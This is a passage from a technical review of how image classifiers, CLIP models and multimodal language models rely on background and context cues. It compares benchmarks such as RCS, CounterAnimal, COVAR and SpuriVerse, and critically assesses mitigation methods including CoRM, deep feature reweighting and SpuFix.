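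The transformer does better than the convolutional network when both are trained on only the 1,000 classes, although its ordinary accuracy is lower (81.1% compared with 84.8%). The 2022 RCS averages would suggest the opposite result. However, the test may favour the transformer, because the four networks whose mistakes helped select the photographs were all convolutional, and one was a smaller ConvNeXt. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, the two architectures differ by only 0.007.

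Neuhaus and colleagues also blame the training set more than the classifier, and the effect of pretraining on ImageNet-21k supports this. Yet networks trained on the same 1,000 classes range from 0.630 for their robust ResNet-50 to 0.882 for VOLO-D5, which uses attention and takes larger images. That gap is larger than the improvement from pretraining. The data seems to largely determine which cues a network learns, but architecture and training also affect how easily those cues mislead it.

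## Image-text models compared

CLIP transformers, which classify images zero-shot by matching them to texts, have the two lowest relative core sensitivity (RCS) scores of the 42 models compared. Singla and colleagues describe these models as "highly susceptible to spurious features". The two CLIP ResNets score higher, but below most supervised convolutional models.

| CLIP model | Clean accuracy | Points lost, noise in context | Points lost, noise in core region | RCS |
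|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 16-pixel patches | 76.62% | 7.31 | 17.70 | 0.145 |
| Transformer, 32-pixel patches | 73.08% | 7.67 | 17.25 | 0.122 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.71% | 12.85 | 37.52 | 0.283 |
| ResNet-101 | 70.93% | 11.20 | 32.93 | 0.222 |

Singla and colleagues conjecture that text may give zero-shot CLIP models an additional source of spurious cues. They don't explain how, but web captions often mention the setting as well as the object, so a caption such as "a duck on a pond" could teach a model to associate the word "duck" with water.

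The CLIP ResNets also use text but score higher than the transformers, so text can't be the whole explanation. Part of the difference in scores comes from the RCS formula, which uses the ratio of accuracies for the two ResNets and the ratio of errors for the transformers. If it used errors for all of them, the ResNets would score 0.218 and 0.212, still above the transformers.

To conclude from these scores that CLIP relies on context more than other models do, one has to assume three things:

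- A zero-shot classifier is comparable with one trained on ImageNet's labels.
- Cues and masks taken from an ImageNet network are suitable for testing CLIP.
- The names of the classes and the wording of the captions do not affect the result.

### Zero-shot and trained classifiers

CLIP makes many errors on clean images, and these lower its RCS. The supervised ViT with the same size and patch width as the first CLIP transformer loses 17.23 points from noise in the core region, almost as many as CLIP, and 5.17 from noise in the context. But it misclassifies only 11.3% of clean images, compared with 23.4% for CLIP, partly because it trained on the test images. If CLIP had the same clean error rate and its losses stayed the same, its RCS would rise from 0.145 to 0.218, closing about 60% of the gap to the supervised ViT's 0.268.

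Noise in the core region reduces the accuracy of the two CLIP transformers 2.4 and 2.2 times as much as noise in the context does. These ratios are among the lowest in the comparison, although the supervised ViT-T/16 has a lower one (2.0).

Singla and colleagues scored their CLIP models only in the zero-shot setting. A fairer test would keep CLIP's image encoder and replace the text vectors with a linear layer trained on ImageNet's labels, as they did for the self-supervised models. If CLIP's score stayed low, the features its encoder had learned would probably be the cause. If the score rose, the text vectors would be a more likely cause, although the new layer would also have trained on the test images.

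Moayeri and colleagues trained a new layer for every model in their RIVAL10 study, and CLIP still had lower relative foreground sensitivity than supervised models. This suggests that CLIP's encoder contributes to its low scores, at least when the task has only ten broad classes.

In the study of 89 models, by contrast, zero-shot CLIP did better on photographs without the usual context than its other results suggest. Wang and colleagues note that the CLIP models were trained on more data than the others. Their result doesn't support the conjecture about text, but it can't separate the effect of text from that of the extra data.

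### ImageNet's cues and CLIP's cues

The core masks used for RCS come from a network trained on ImageNet. If CLIP recognises an otter partly by its tail and that network does not, the tail may lie outside the mask. Noise added to the tail would then count as noise in the context, and CLIP would seem to rely on context when it was using part of the animal.

The tests on natural photographs use lists of cues found in ImageNet networks. The noise tests on loggerhead turtles and three-toed sloths showed that CLIP shares some of these cues, but it has presumably also learned others from its web data. These tests would miss those other cues and make CLIP look less dependent on context than it is.

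### Class names and captions

The name of a class can also cause errors. *From What to How* (2025) looked for the internal components of several CLIP transformers that contribute unusually strongly to confident predictions of an ImageNet class. Inspecting them revealed more than 220 failure cases of four kinds:

- names with several meanings, such as "crane", which can be a bird or a machine;
- compound names, such as "Egyptian cat";
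- written words in the image;
- spurious visual features.

*From What to How* then measured how well models separate real images of a class from misleading ones. The misleading images included 50 of the spurious features that Neuhaus and colleagues had found. CLIP was more robust to spurious features than linear classifiers were, but did much worse with ambiguous names and written words. More detailed captions helped, especially with written words.

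Class names affect zero-shot accuracy, but it's harder to tell how much they affect RCS. If CLIP associates "crane" with the machine, it will misclassify the bird with or without noise, and the extra errors will move its RCS towards zero. Singla and colleagues averaged the text vectors of eight caption templates for each class, which reduces the influence of any one template but does not make the class name less ambiguous.

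### CounterAnimal

In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) object that most tests of CLIP's robustness were designed for ImageNet models. They built a dataset, CounterAnimal, from photographs that are easy or hard for CLIP itself to classify.

The researchers downloaded 300 to 800 recent photographs for each animal name in ImageNet from iNaturalist, a website where people share wildlife sightings. They removed photographs with wrong labels, damaged pixels, several kinds of object or a largely hidden animal. They then labelled the background of each remaining photograph as one of 14 types, such as snow, grass, water or sky.

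Next, they classified the photographs with a CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, which contains 400 million captioned web images. They kept a class if the model's accuracy differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. For each of these classes, they put the photographs with the highest-accuracy background in the easy group and those with the lowest-accuracy background in the hard group. The final dataset has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% in trees.

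The table shows results for some of the 21 CLIP models and 15 ImageNet models tested. Each model classified images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. DataComp and DFN are datasets of captioned images filtered for quality.

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 67.13% | 36.95% | 30.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's | 69.13% | 45.62% | 23.51 |
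| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.84% | 64.36% | 15.48 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's | 73.08% | 56.56% | 16.52 |
| VGG-11 | ImageNet | 73.37% | 56.12% | 17.25 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B | 85.03% | 70.61% | 14.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 84.97% | 74.98% | 9.99 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 89.29% | 79.90% | 9.39 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.12% | 81.47% | 7.65 |

Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP models to the spurious features in CounterAnimal. Every CLIP ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 has a larger drop in accuracy from the easy to the hard photographs than the ImageNet model with the same architecture. The difference is less consistent between models with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. The ImageNet ViT-B/16 is 4.4 points more accurate on the hard photographs than the DFN-trained CLIP model that matches it on the easy ones, but OpenAI's CLIP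 ViT-B/16 does about as well as VGG-11.

### Choosing the groups by CLIP's own errors

The comparison uses the backgrounds on which one CLIP model was most and least accurate, which puts CLIP models at a disadvantage. Some backgrounds would have lower accuracy than others by chance, or because the photographs happened to show awkward poses. Selecting the extremes adds these differences to that model's measured drop, which is indeed the largest of all 36. Other CLIP models also classify by text and often have similar training data, so they probably share more of its errors than ImageNet models do.

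Wang, Lin and colleagues chose this design to find spurious features that CLIP has learned. They show that the drop is not specific to one model, since two other CLIP transformers trained on LAION-400M lose more than 17 points. When they study the effects of model size and training data, they leave out ViT-B/32 and LAION-400M to avoid the bias. But they still compare CLIP with ImageNet models using groups chosen based on CLIP's errors.

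Spurious ImageNet has the opposite bias, because Neuhaus and colleagues selected its photographs partly by the errors of ImageNet networks. *From What to How* used cues from that work and found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers. In both cases, the type of model that did worse was the one whose errors were used to help select the test images. Neither result shows which type relies more on context in general. The CounterAnimal website, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, states that ImageNet models "are more robust than CLIPs", but the evidence supports this only for the features in CounterAnimal.

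This problem affects comparisons among CLIP models less. Larger models generally have smaller drops. Training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which provides about five times as many pairs, reduces the drop only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Filtered data seems to help more. The drop for ViT-L/14 is 9.4 points with DataComp-1B and 16.0 with LAION-2B, which has about twice as many pairs.

### Whether training on text makes a difference

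Wang, Lin and colleagues also use a simplified model to study why CLIP learns spurious features. Each example has a label of 1 or −1, a core feature and a spurious feature. The core feature varies around the label with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. The spurious feature varies around $\mu$ or $-\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and its sign matches the label with probability $p$, which is close to 1 in training. A linear image encoder and a linear text encoder learn from these examples with a simplified version of CLIP's loss.

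The theorem assumes that the spurious feature is stronger and less noisy than the core feature. On examples where the spurious feature has the wrong sign, the error rate is then at least about $1-\Phi(\kappa)$, where $\Phi(\kappa)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $\kappa$, and

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_c^2 + 2 - 2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma_c^2)^2\sigma_c^2 + (2\mu p - 1)^2\sigma_s^2}} .$$

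For example, if $\sigma_c = 1$, $\sigma_s = 0.5$, $\mu = 2$ and $p$ is almost 1, then $\kappa = -1/2.5 = -0.4$, and the model gets at least 65.5% of these examples wrong, which is worse than guessing. The theorem shows that matching images to text does not prevent a model from learning context. Because it doesn't compare CLIP's loss with ordinary supervised training, it doesn't show that text makes the problem worse.

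Wang, Lin and colleagues compared CLIP's loss with ordinary supervised training on a dataset of nine object classes, each with its own background colour in 80% of the training images. They trained CLIP models further with each method, then tested them on images with different background colours. CLIP's loss gave no meaningful advantage, even when the captions named the background colour. The two methods performed similarly, so the experiment does not support the conjecture that text adds to the problem, at least for a simple cue like colour.

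### Whether backgrounds explain the CounterAnimal drop

Researchers still treat the CounterAnimal drop as evidence that CLIP relies on backgrounds, as *SwordBench* (2026) does. But photographs with different backgrounds can also differ in other ways. A vulture against the sky is probably flying with its wings spread, while one in a tree is perched and may be partly hidden by leaves.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested this with OCCAM, a method that separates an object from its background before classifying it. For two large CLIP models trained on filtered data, the gap between the groups stayed at around 10% for one and 6% for the other, with or without OCCAM. Background cues therefore can't be the only cause of the gap for these models. The animals in the hard group may be harder to recognise.

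Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, go further and argue that most errors on CounterAnimal are confusions between similar species. They developed a method for measuring how much each region of an image contributes to CLIP's answer:

1. They sort the vectors of the image's patches into groups of similar patches, so that one group might cover the animal and another the water.
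2. They block attention to one group in every layer, so that its content can't reach the class token.
3. They measure how far the similarity between the image and the text of a class falls.

If the original similarity is $s$ and the similarity without group $k$ is $s_k$, the importance of the group is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)} .$$

Blocking a whole group of patches can reveal that a model depends on a stretch of water, which removing one patch at a time might miss. To test their method, Agarwal and colleagues took the pixels it rated most important, replaced them with noise a few at a time, and measured CLIP's average accuracy as the noise spread. The average was 18% with their method and 25% with the next best one. Lower is better because it means the method found regions CLIP relied on.

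For each wrong answer, the importance map of the predicted class is compared with an automatically generated outline of the foreground. An error counts as background-driven if the map fits the background better. If the map fits the foreground better, GPT-4o is used to judge whether the predicted and correct classes look alike.

On CounterAnimal, a CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy group and 7.3% in the hard group were background-driven, while 60.4% of all errors were confusions between similar classes, such as jaguar and cheetah. Background-driven errors therefore affected about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones. By this measure, they account for about a tenth of the accuracy gap between the groups.

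### Why a confusion between species can still involve the background

The importance map shows why an image matches the predicted class, but not why it matches that class better than the correct one. Suppose the animal in a photograph of a jaguar adds 0.20 to the image's similarity with both "jaguar" and "cheetah", while the surrounding grassland adds 0.01 to "jaguar" and 0.03 to "cheetah". CLIP would answer "cheetah" only because of the grassland, but the animal would account for 87% of the similarity with "cheetah", so the method would count the mistake as foreground-driven.

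These numbers are invented. Background is most likely to change a model's answer when two species look alike, because a small change in similarity scores is then enough to switch it. The background could therefore cause many errors even if most errors are confusions between similar species. Measuring how much each image region contributes to the difference between the image's similarity scores for the two species names would separate the errors caused by background from the rest.

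The count also depends on what the outlines include. Agarwal and colleagues asked the outlining program for the class object and for "foreground objects", so that it would include distracting objects such as a bucket. An error caused by a bucket next to an animal therefore counts as foreground-driven, although the bucket is context and would be a spurious feature if it often appeared with the animal. The figures of 6.2% and 7.3% exclude such errors.

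The study shows that a drop in accuracy on CounterAnimal does not directly measure reliance on background. The study's low estimate of how many errors the background causes is less convincing.

### COVAR

Agarwal and colleagues built another dataset, COVAR, to vary the background separately from other properties of an image. They took 50 images from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 settings, such as a beach, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered versions of each, changing the object's size, position, orientation or viewpoint, which brought the total to 396,000 images.

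Changing the background lowered CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy by 23.8 points on average. Accuracy fell by more than 50 points for slugs and water ouzels but barely changed for chimpanzees and warplanes. The editing may have caused some of the drop by altering the objects or leaving artefacts, but some mistakes fit the new background. For example, CLIP classified a small elephant on a railway track as a freight car, and a barn spider on a beach as a crab.

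The table shows results for seven of the 18 models tested, which are all versions of CLIP or SigLIP, a similar image-text model. The last two columns give background-driven errors as a percentage of all errors.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new background | Accuracy, smaller object | Background-driven, new background | Background-driven, smaller object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
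| ViT-B/16, OpenAI's | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp-1B | 55.8% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 50.7% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp-1B | 55.7% | 27.2% | 14.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6% | 33.5% | 17.8% | 32.7% |
| ViT-H/14, DFN-5B, 378-pixel images | 65.2% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 30.4% |
| SigLIP2 ViT-B/32, WebLI | 54.8% | 25.6% | 36.0% | 45.7% |

Shrinking the object has the largest effect on background-driven errors. It lowers every model's accuracy and roughly doubles the background-driven share of errors for most of them. Fatima, Jung and Keuper likewise found that ImageNet networks depended more on the background when the object was small. Changing the viewpoint lowers accuracy slightly more on average but changes the background-driven share much less, so making a task harder does not always raise that share.

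Agarwal and colleagues conclude that size alone does not make models robust. ViT-L/14 and the much larger ViT-bigG/14, both trained on LAION-2B, each make background-driven errors on about 7% of the images with new backgrounds. In the CounterAnimal results, however, larger models had smaller drops. Larger models may make fewer errors of other kinds, which would reduce their CounterAnimal drop without changing their reliance on background.

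They also conclude that filtered data reduces reliance on background, but their results barely support this. For ViT-L/14, the background-driven share with new backgrounds is 15.7% with DataComp-1B and 16.9% with LAION-2B. For ViT-B/32, the share is higher with DataComp-1B than with OpenAI's data. Smaller patches have a clearer effect in the DataComp models, which agrees with the RCS results for patch size.

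COVAR includes no models trained only on ImageNet, so it can't settle whether CLIP relies on context more than they do.

### From CLIP to multimodal language models

Many multimodal language models combine a CLIP image encoder with a language model, so they may inherit CLIP's reliance on context. Wang, Lin and colleagues tested two of them on CounterAnimal, giving them 20 easily confused classes to choose from. MiniGPT4's accuracy fell from 48.0% on the easy photographs to 39.7% on the hard ones, and LLaVA-1.5's fell from 40.1% to 30.1%.

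These drops of 8 and 10 points are smaller than those of most CLIP models, but the language models got fewer answers right to begin with. LLaVA lost a quarter of its correct answers, compared with 18% for OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. This comparison is also rough, because the CLIP model chose among 1,000 classes.

The SpurLens tests by Hosseini and colleagues showed that strong cues can make multimodal models report objects that aren't there. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of questions, such as what the weather is like or what a person is doing. They started with 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing collections and kept the 11,225 that GPT-4o answered incorrectly. GPT-4o then flagged 1,717 of these errors as ones that might come from a spurious feature, and people accepted 194 of them.

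For each accepted question, Yang and colleagues generated ten images with the spurious feature and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. One question is about the weather, for instance, and its spurious feature is an umbrella on a sunny day. They kept the 124 questions for which at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the images with the feature.

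Each group has only ten images, so some questions could pass by chance. If the feature had no effect and the three models each independently got half the answers right, about a third of the questions would pass. The actual figure was 64%, so chance probably doesn't explain most of the passes.

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the 124 original images and the 1,240 generated images with the spurious feature. For comparison, they used 1,240 random questions from the same collections. The table shows the accuracy of seven models.

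| Model | Original images | Generated images with the feature | Random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 37.1% | 42.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

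All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, which suggests that different models tend to choose the same wrong answers. But the ranking on these images is unfair to GPT-4o, because they were selected using its errors. GPT-4o ties for last place on them and comes third on the generated images. The random questions may be easier for other reasons, so the generated images without the feature would be a better comparison.

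SpuriVerse also uses "spurious" more broadly than Salient ImageNet does. A third of its questions involve objects that often appear together, such as ski poles that lead a model to answer that a walker is skiing. In other questions, the mistake comes from the appearance of the object itself, not its context, as when a mannequin looks like a person or a scarf looks like a stuffed toy. The newest models tested, o3 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and models released in 2026 may do better.

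Asking models to reason step by step helped little on the original images. Asking them to describe possible spurious features and then ignore them helped more, raising GPT-4o's accuracy from 16.1% to 41.9% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 37.9% to 51.6%.

Further training had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on generated images with spurious features and tested it on original images with features that were not in the training set. Its accuracy rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its accuracy on random questions fell from 81.2% to 67.2%. They suggest that the model had relied on shortcuts to answer ordinary questions and learned in training to pay more attention to the whole scene.

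A less favourable explanation is that the model may have learned to reject whatever answer the most obvious cue suggested, because that cue pointed to a wrong answer in every training example. This would help when an umbrella appears in sunshine but hurt when it appears in rain.

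## Training models to ignore labelled context

Researchers can also use labels of core and spurious features to train networks to rely less on context. Several groups have done this and report better scores on their tests of reliance. But a network can score better without relying less on context, such as by learning to tolerate the noise that a test adds. A gain is more convincing if it also appears on a measure that the training did not target.

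### Core Risk Minimization

Singla and colleagues call their method Core Risk Minimization (CoRM). Like ordinary training, it minimises the average loss on the training images, but with noise outside the core region:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, L\big(\theta,\; x + z \odot (1-c),\; y\big)\Big].$$

Here $c$ is the core mask, $z$ is the noise, and $\theta$, $y$ and $L$ are still the weights, the label and the loss. If a network recognises otters by the water, noise on the water should increase its loss, so training should push it towards using the animal. For an image without a core mask, $c$ is 1 everywhere, so the method adds no noise and training is ordinary. Singla and colleagues wanted ordinary training for these images because context is sometimes the best evidence, as when a flame hides the match.

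The inner average covers every possible noise pattern, so in practice the researchers drew one pattern per image. Networks overfitted to the noise and became less accurate on clean images, so the researchers left the noise out of about half of the batches, chosen at random.

They combined this with saliency regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{sal}} = \big\| (1-c) \odot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \big\|^2 .$$

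The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how quickly the loss changes as each pixel value changes. The penalty is large when small changes to the context would have a large effect on the loss.

Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on the training set of Salient ImageNet-1M and averaged the results over four runs. They did not use random cropping because their masks fitted only the standard central crop. They aimed to show that the approach was feasible rather than to reach the highest accuracy.

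| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.37% ± 0.67 | 52.02% ± 1.95 | 12.12% ± 1.75 | 0.624 ± 0.035 |
| Noise outside the core | 73.74% ± 0.69 | 59.23% ± 6.36 | 11.49% ± 5.67 | 0.692 ± 0.102 |
| Gradient penalty | 75.06% ± 0.11 | 54.37% ± 1.66 | 12.37% ± 2.39 | 0.633 ± 0.053 |
| Both | 74.95% ± 0.19 | 63.86% ± 2.92 | 8.97% ± 2.95 | 0.759 ± 0.063 |

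With both techniques, noise in the context lowers accuracy by 11 points instead of 22, and clean accuracy does not fall. Relative core sensitivity (RCS) would still rise, from 0.29 to 0.43, if the score used error rates for both networks, so the formula's two halves do not explain the rise.

### The same noise in training and testing

CoRM trains networks on the same kind of noisy images that researchers use to measure core accuracy. The test masks are somewhat larger because they are dilated, but the training and test masks come from the same robust network. One would expect this similarity to raise the core accuracy of networks trained with CoRM.

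The gradient penalty also prepares a network for this test, though less obviously. Write $g$ for the gradient. Faint noise in the context changes the loss by about $g \cdot (z \odot (1-c))$, and the average square of this change is

$$\sigma^2 \,\big\|(1-c) \odot g\big\|^2 = \sigma^2 L_{\text{sal}} .$$

Reducing the penalty therefore reduces the effect of faint noise in the context. The test noise is too strong for this approximation to hold strictly, but the test still measures much the same sensitivity to context noise that the penalty reduces.

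Accuracy with noise on the object fell from 12.12% to 8.97%. Greater tolerance of noise in general would have raised this accuracy, so it can't be the whole explanation. But the network could have learned another shortcut. Whenever a training image contained noise, the noise was outside the core region, so the object was in the clean part. A network that learned to rely on the clean part would have higher core accuracy. It would also have lower spurious accuracy, because the clean part is the context when the noise is on the object. Its RCS would rise even if it used context as much as before in ordinary photographs.

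The overfitting to noise fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. All three measures of reliance in the table use noise, so they can't rule it out. Networks trained with only the gradient penalty could not have learned this shortcut, because their training included no noise, but the penalty raised RCS by only 0.009, far less than the variation between runs.

### Retraining the last layer on Hard ImageNet

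Moayeri and colleagues tested CoRM on a wider range of measures. They retrained only the last layer of the DeiT and ResNet-50 from their ablation tests, using Hard ImageNet's outlines as core masks.

They also tried deep feature reweighting (DFR), an existing method that retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images with and without the spurious cue. For each class, they used the 100 training images with the highest spuriosity and the 100 with the lowest.

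The table shows accuracy on intact images and on images with the object removed (ablation), relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) at two noise levels, and how much the GradCAM heatmap overlaps the object. Lower accuracy after ablation, higher RFS and greater overlap suggest that a model relies less on context.

| Network and training | Intact | Grey object | Grey box | Tile | RFS, σ = 0.25 | RFS, σ = 0.5 | Overlap |
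|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT, ordinary | 96.79 | 84.22 | 80.48 | 81.15 | −0.19 | −0.35 | 20.90 |
| DeiT, CoRM | 96.39 | 81.02 | 78.74 | 80.75 | 0.02 | −0.19 | 21.57 |
| DeiT, DFR | 96.66 | 81.28 | 77.01 | 77.94 | −0.20 | −0.33 | 21.63 |
| DeiT, both | 96.52 | 82.35 | 77.01 | 77.81 | −0.10 | −0.29 | 21.99 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 94.25 | 75.94 | 69.39 | 67.38 | −0.18 | −0.27 | 18.44 |
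| ResNet-50, CoRM | 92.91 | 76.20 | 69.12 | 68.32 | −0.08 | −0.27 | 20.43 |
| ResNet-50, DFR | 94.39 | 73.53 | 67.51 | 66.71 | −0.27 | −0.35 | 18.39 |
| ResNet-50, both | 91.31 | 72.59 | 63.64 | 63.90 | −0.23 | −0.31 | 20.35 |

The table doesn't support Moayeri and colleagues' claim that the two methods improve the results "across all metrics". CoRM raises DeiT's RFS from −0.19 to 0.02, so noise in the context no longer does more harm than noise on the object. But when the object is greyed out, CoRM lowers DeiT's accuracy only from 84.22% to 81.02%, or by about 24 images out of 750. That accuracy is still far above the 6.7% expected from guessing. For ResNet-50, CoRM slightly raises accuracy in two of the three ablations.

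The ablation results don't prove that CoRM failed, because a network that uses the object may also be able to do without it, as Swin's results suggested. They do show that these networks can still get nearly all the information they need from the context. The GradCAM overlap improves a little, especially for ResNet-50, but this isn't fully independent evidence, because CoRM penalises gradients outside the object and GradCAM builds its heatmaps from gradients.

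DFR has almost the opposite results. It lowers accuracy in every ablation for both networks, by 0.7 to 3.5 points, and hardly changes accuracy on intact images. But ResNet-50's RFS worsens from −0.18 to −0.27. This may be because the new layer was trained on only 3,000 images instead of 19,097, making it less robust to noise.

Balancing each class separately may also have limited what DFR could achieve, because it weakens the correlation between spurious features and classes without removing it. Suppose that half of the ski images show snow and that, apart from dog sleds, no other class does. A snowy photograph then still almost certainly shows skis or a dog sled, so snow still helps the new layer classify it. Removing the correlation would require snow to be equally common in every class, including patios and swimming caps.

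The frozen features also limit both methods. If a feature responds to skis and snow together, a new last layer can give it more or less weight but can't separate the two. Moayeri and colleagues leave training whole networks on these outlines to later work.

### A later test of deep feature reweighting

In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper tested DFR on their images of resized objects pasted onto different backgrounds. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on 400 images per class, 320 of which showed larger objects on their own backgrounds. They then used DFR to retrain the last layer on equal numbers of images from all 12 combinations of size, position and background.

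They grouped the test images by difficulty. The easy group has objects at the two larger sizes on their own backgrounds, and the hard group has objects at the two smaller sizes on random backgrounds.

| Training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 65.39% | 48.50% | 16.54% |
| Further training | 74.84% | 66.67% | 57.56% |
| Further training, then DFR | 72.47% | 65.65% | 59.79% |

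DFR gained 2.2 points on the hard group and lost 2.4 on the easy one, so average accuracy stayed at about 66%. The effect is small, especially since the balanced training images were made the same way as the test images. The further training helped far more, even though few of its images showed small objects on random backgrounds.

Fatima, Jung and Keuper trained a whole ResNet-50 on equal numbers of images from all 12 combinations. It averages 62.2% on the hard group and 75.1% on the easy one, better than DFR on both. This suggests that changing the features helps more than reweighting them, although the networks may have seen different numbers of balanced images.

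### Retraining on low-spuriosity images

Wang and colleagues retrained the existing last layers of five models using only images that lack the spurious feature, such as otters on land. For each of the 357 classes with a labelled spurious feature, they used the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity. The models included ResNets and vision transformers with supervised, self-supervised and adversarial training. Retraining took minutes on one graphics processor because each image had to pass through the frozen layers only once.

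The spuriosity gap between images with and without the usual cues shrank by 10 to 20 percentage points, while validation accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on 100 random images per class did not close the gap, so the choice of images matters.

Wang and colleagues stopped training once the gap fell below 5 points, so its small final size partly reflects when they stopped. They also used the same neural features to rank images for training and testing. If these features track something other than the cue, such as poor visibility, both training and testing share the error.

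A smaller gap can also come from lower accuracy on images with the cue. For example, a model might correctly classify 90% of otters in water and 70% of otters on land before retraining, then 78% and 75% afterward. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 3, mostly because accuracy on otters in water falls by 12 points. Something similar seems to have happened here, since the models retrained on random images were far more accurate on high-spuriosity images than those retrained on low-spuriosity ones.

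The retrained layer may have learned to treat water as evidence against "otter", because its training images included few otters in water, while water is a core feature of other classes, such as lakeshore. The model would then still depend on context, but water would lower its score for "otter" instead of raising it.

### Subtracting a cue's contribution

Neuhaus and colleagues correct a classifier without training it. Their method, SpuFix, uses neural PCA, which splits the score of class $i$ into the contributions $\alpha_l(x)$ of separate components. If $S_i$ is the set of components that people have labelled spurious for the class, the corrected score is

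$$s_i^{\text{fix}}(x) = s_i(x) - \sum_{l \in S_i} \max\big(\alpha_l(x),\, 0\big).$$

If a bird feeder adds 2.8 to the score for "hummingbird", SpuFix subtracts 2.8. It leaves negative contributions alone.

The components come from one robust ResNet-50, so other networks need an extra step. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in the other network's weighted features that varies most closely with $\alpha_l$ over the class's training images. Writing $\tilde\psi(x)$ for these features and $\bar{\tilde\psi}$ for their average, the direction is

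$$b_l = \frac{\sum_n \big(\tilde\psi(x_n) - \bar{\tilde\psi}\big)\,\alpha_l(x_n)}{\big\|\sum_n \big(\tilde\psi(x_n) - \bar{\tilde\psi}\big)\,\alpha_l(x_n)\big\|} .$$

They then remove the positive contribution along this direction without needing new labels, and they adjust for overlap when a class has several spurious components.

The table shows the effect on Spurious ImageNet, where a perfect network has an area under the curve (AUC) of 1.

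| Network | AUC before | AUC after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.630 | 0.763 | 57.4% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.819 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.859 | 81.1% | 81.1% |
| VOLO-D5 | 0.882 | 0.907 | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet-21k first | 0.910 | 0.913 | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet-21k first | 0.917 | 0.925 | 86.0% | 85.9% |

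The correction barely reduces clean accuracy. Neuhaus and colleagues consider even the robust network's 0.6-point loss partly a good sign, because some of the answers it no longer gets right had relied on context, as in test images labelled "puck" where no puck is visible.

The robust network's large gain is not very surprising, because Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet from photographs with high values of $\alpha_l$ for the same components, and SpuFix subtracts exactly these values from the robust network's scores. The other networks are a fairer test, though still not an independent one. Their improvements are small, with the correction closing about 8% of ConvNeXt-L's gap to a perfect AUC and about 21% of VOLO-D5's.

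SpuFix also corrects only mistakes caused by the presence of a spurious cue. The contributions $\alpha_l$ are measured relative to the class average, so an image without the cue can have a negative contribution, which SpuFix keeps. A photo of a hummingbird with no feeder can therefore still get a lower hummingbird score because the feeder is missing.

### Gains beyond the training target

DFR is the clearest example of a gain that carries over to another measure. Its training included no ablated images, yet accuracy after ablation fell for both networks. This drop is an improvement of only a few points, however, and the noise test contradicts it for ResNet-50. CoRM improves under ablation only for DeiT, and by just as little, so its large improvements hold only on tests that use noise.

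SpuFix improves results on natural photographs that were not used to fit its correction, but the components used in the correction also helped select those photographs. The published evidence on retraining with low-spuriosity images consists of measurements of the gap the method was designed to close and the accuracy lost. Testing the retrained models on photographs of cues without objects, and the CoRM networks on photographs of otters out of water, would show more about their reliance on context than further gains on the measures already used to evaluate them.
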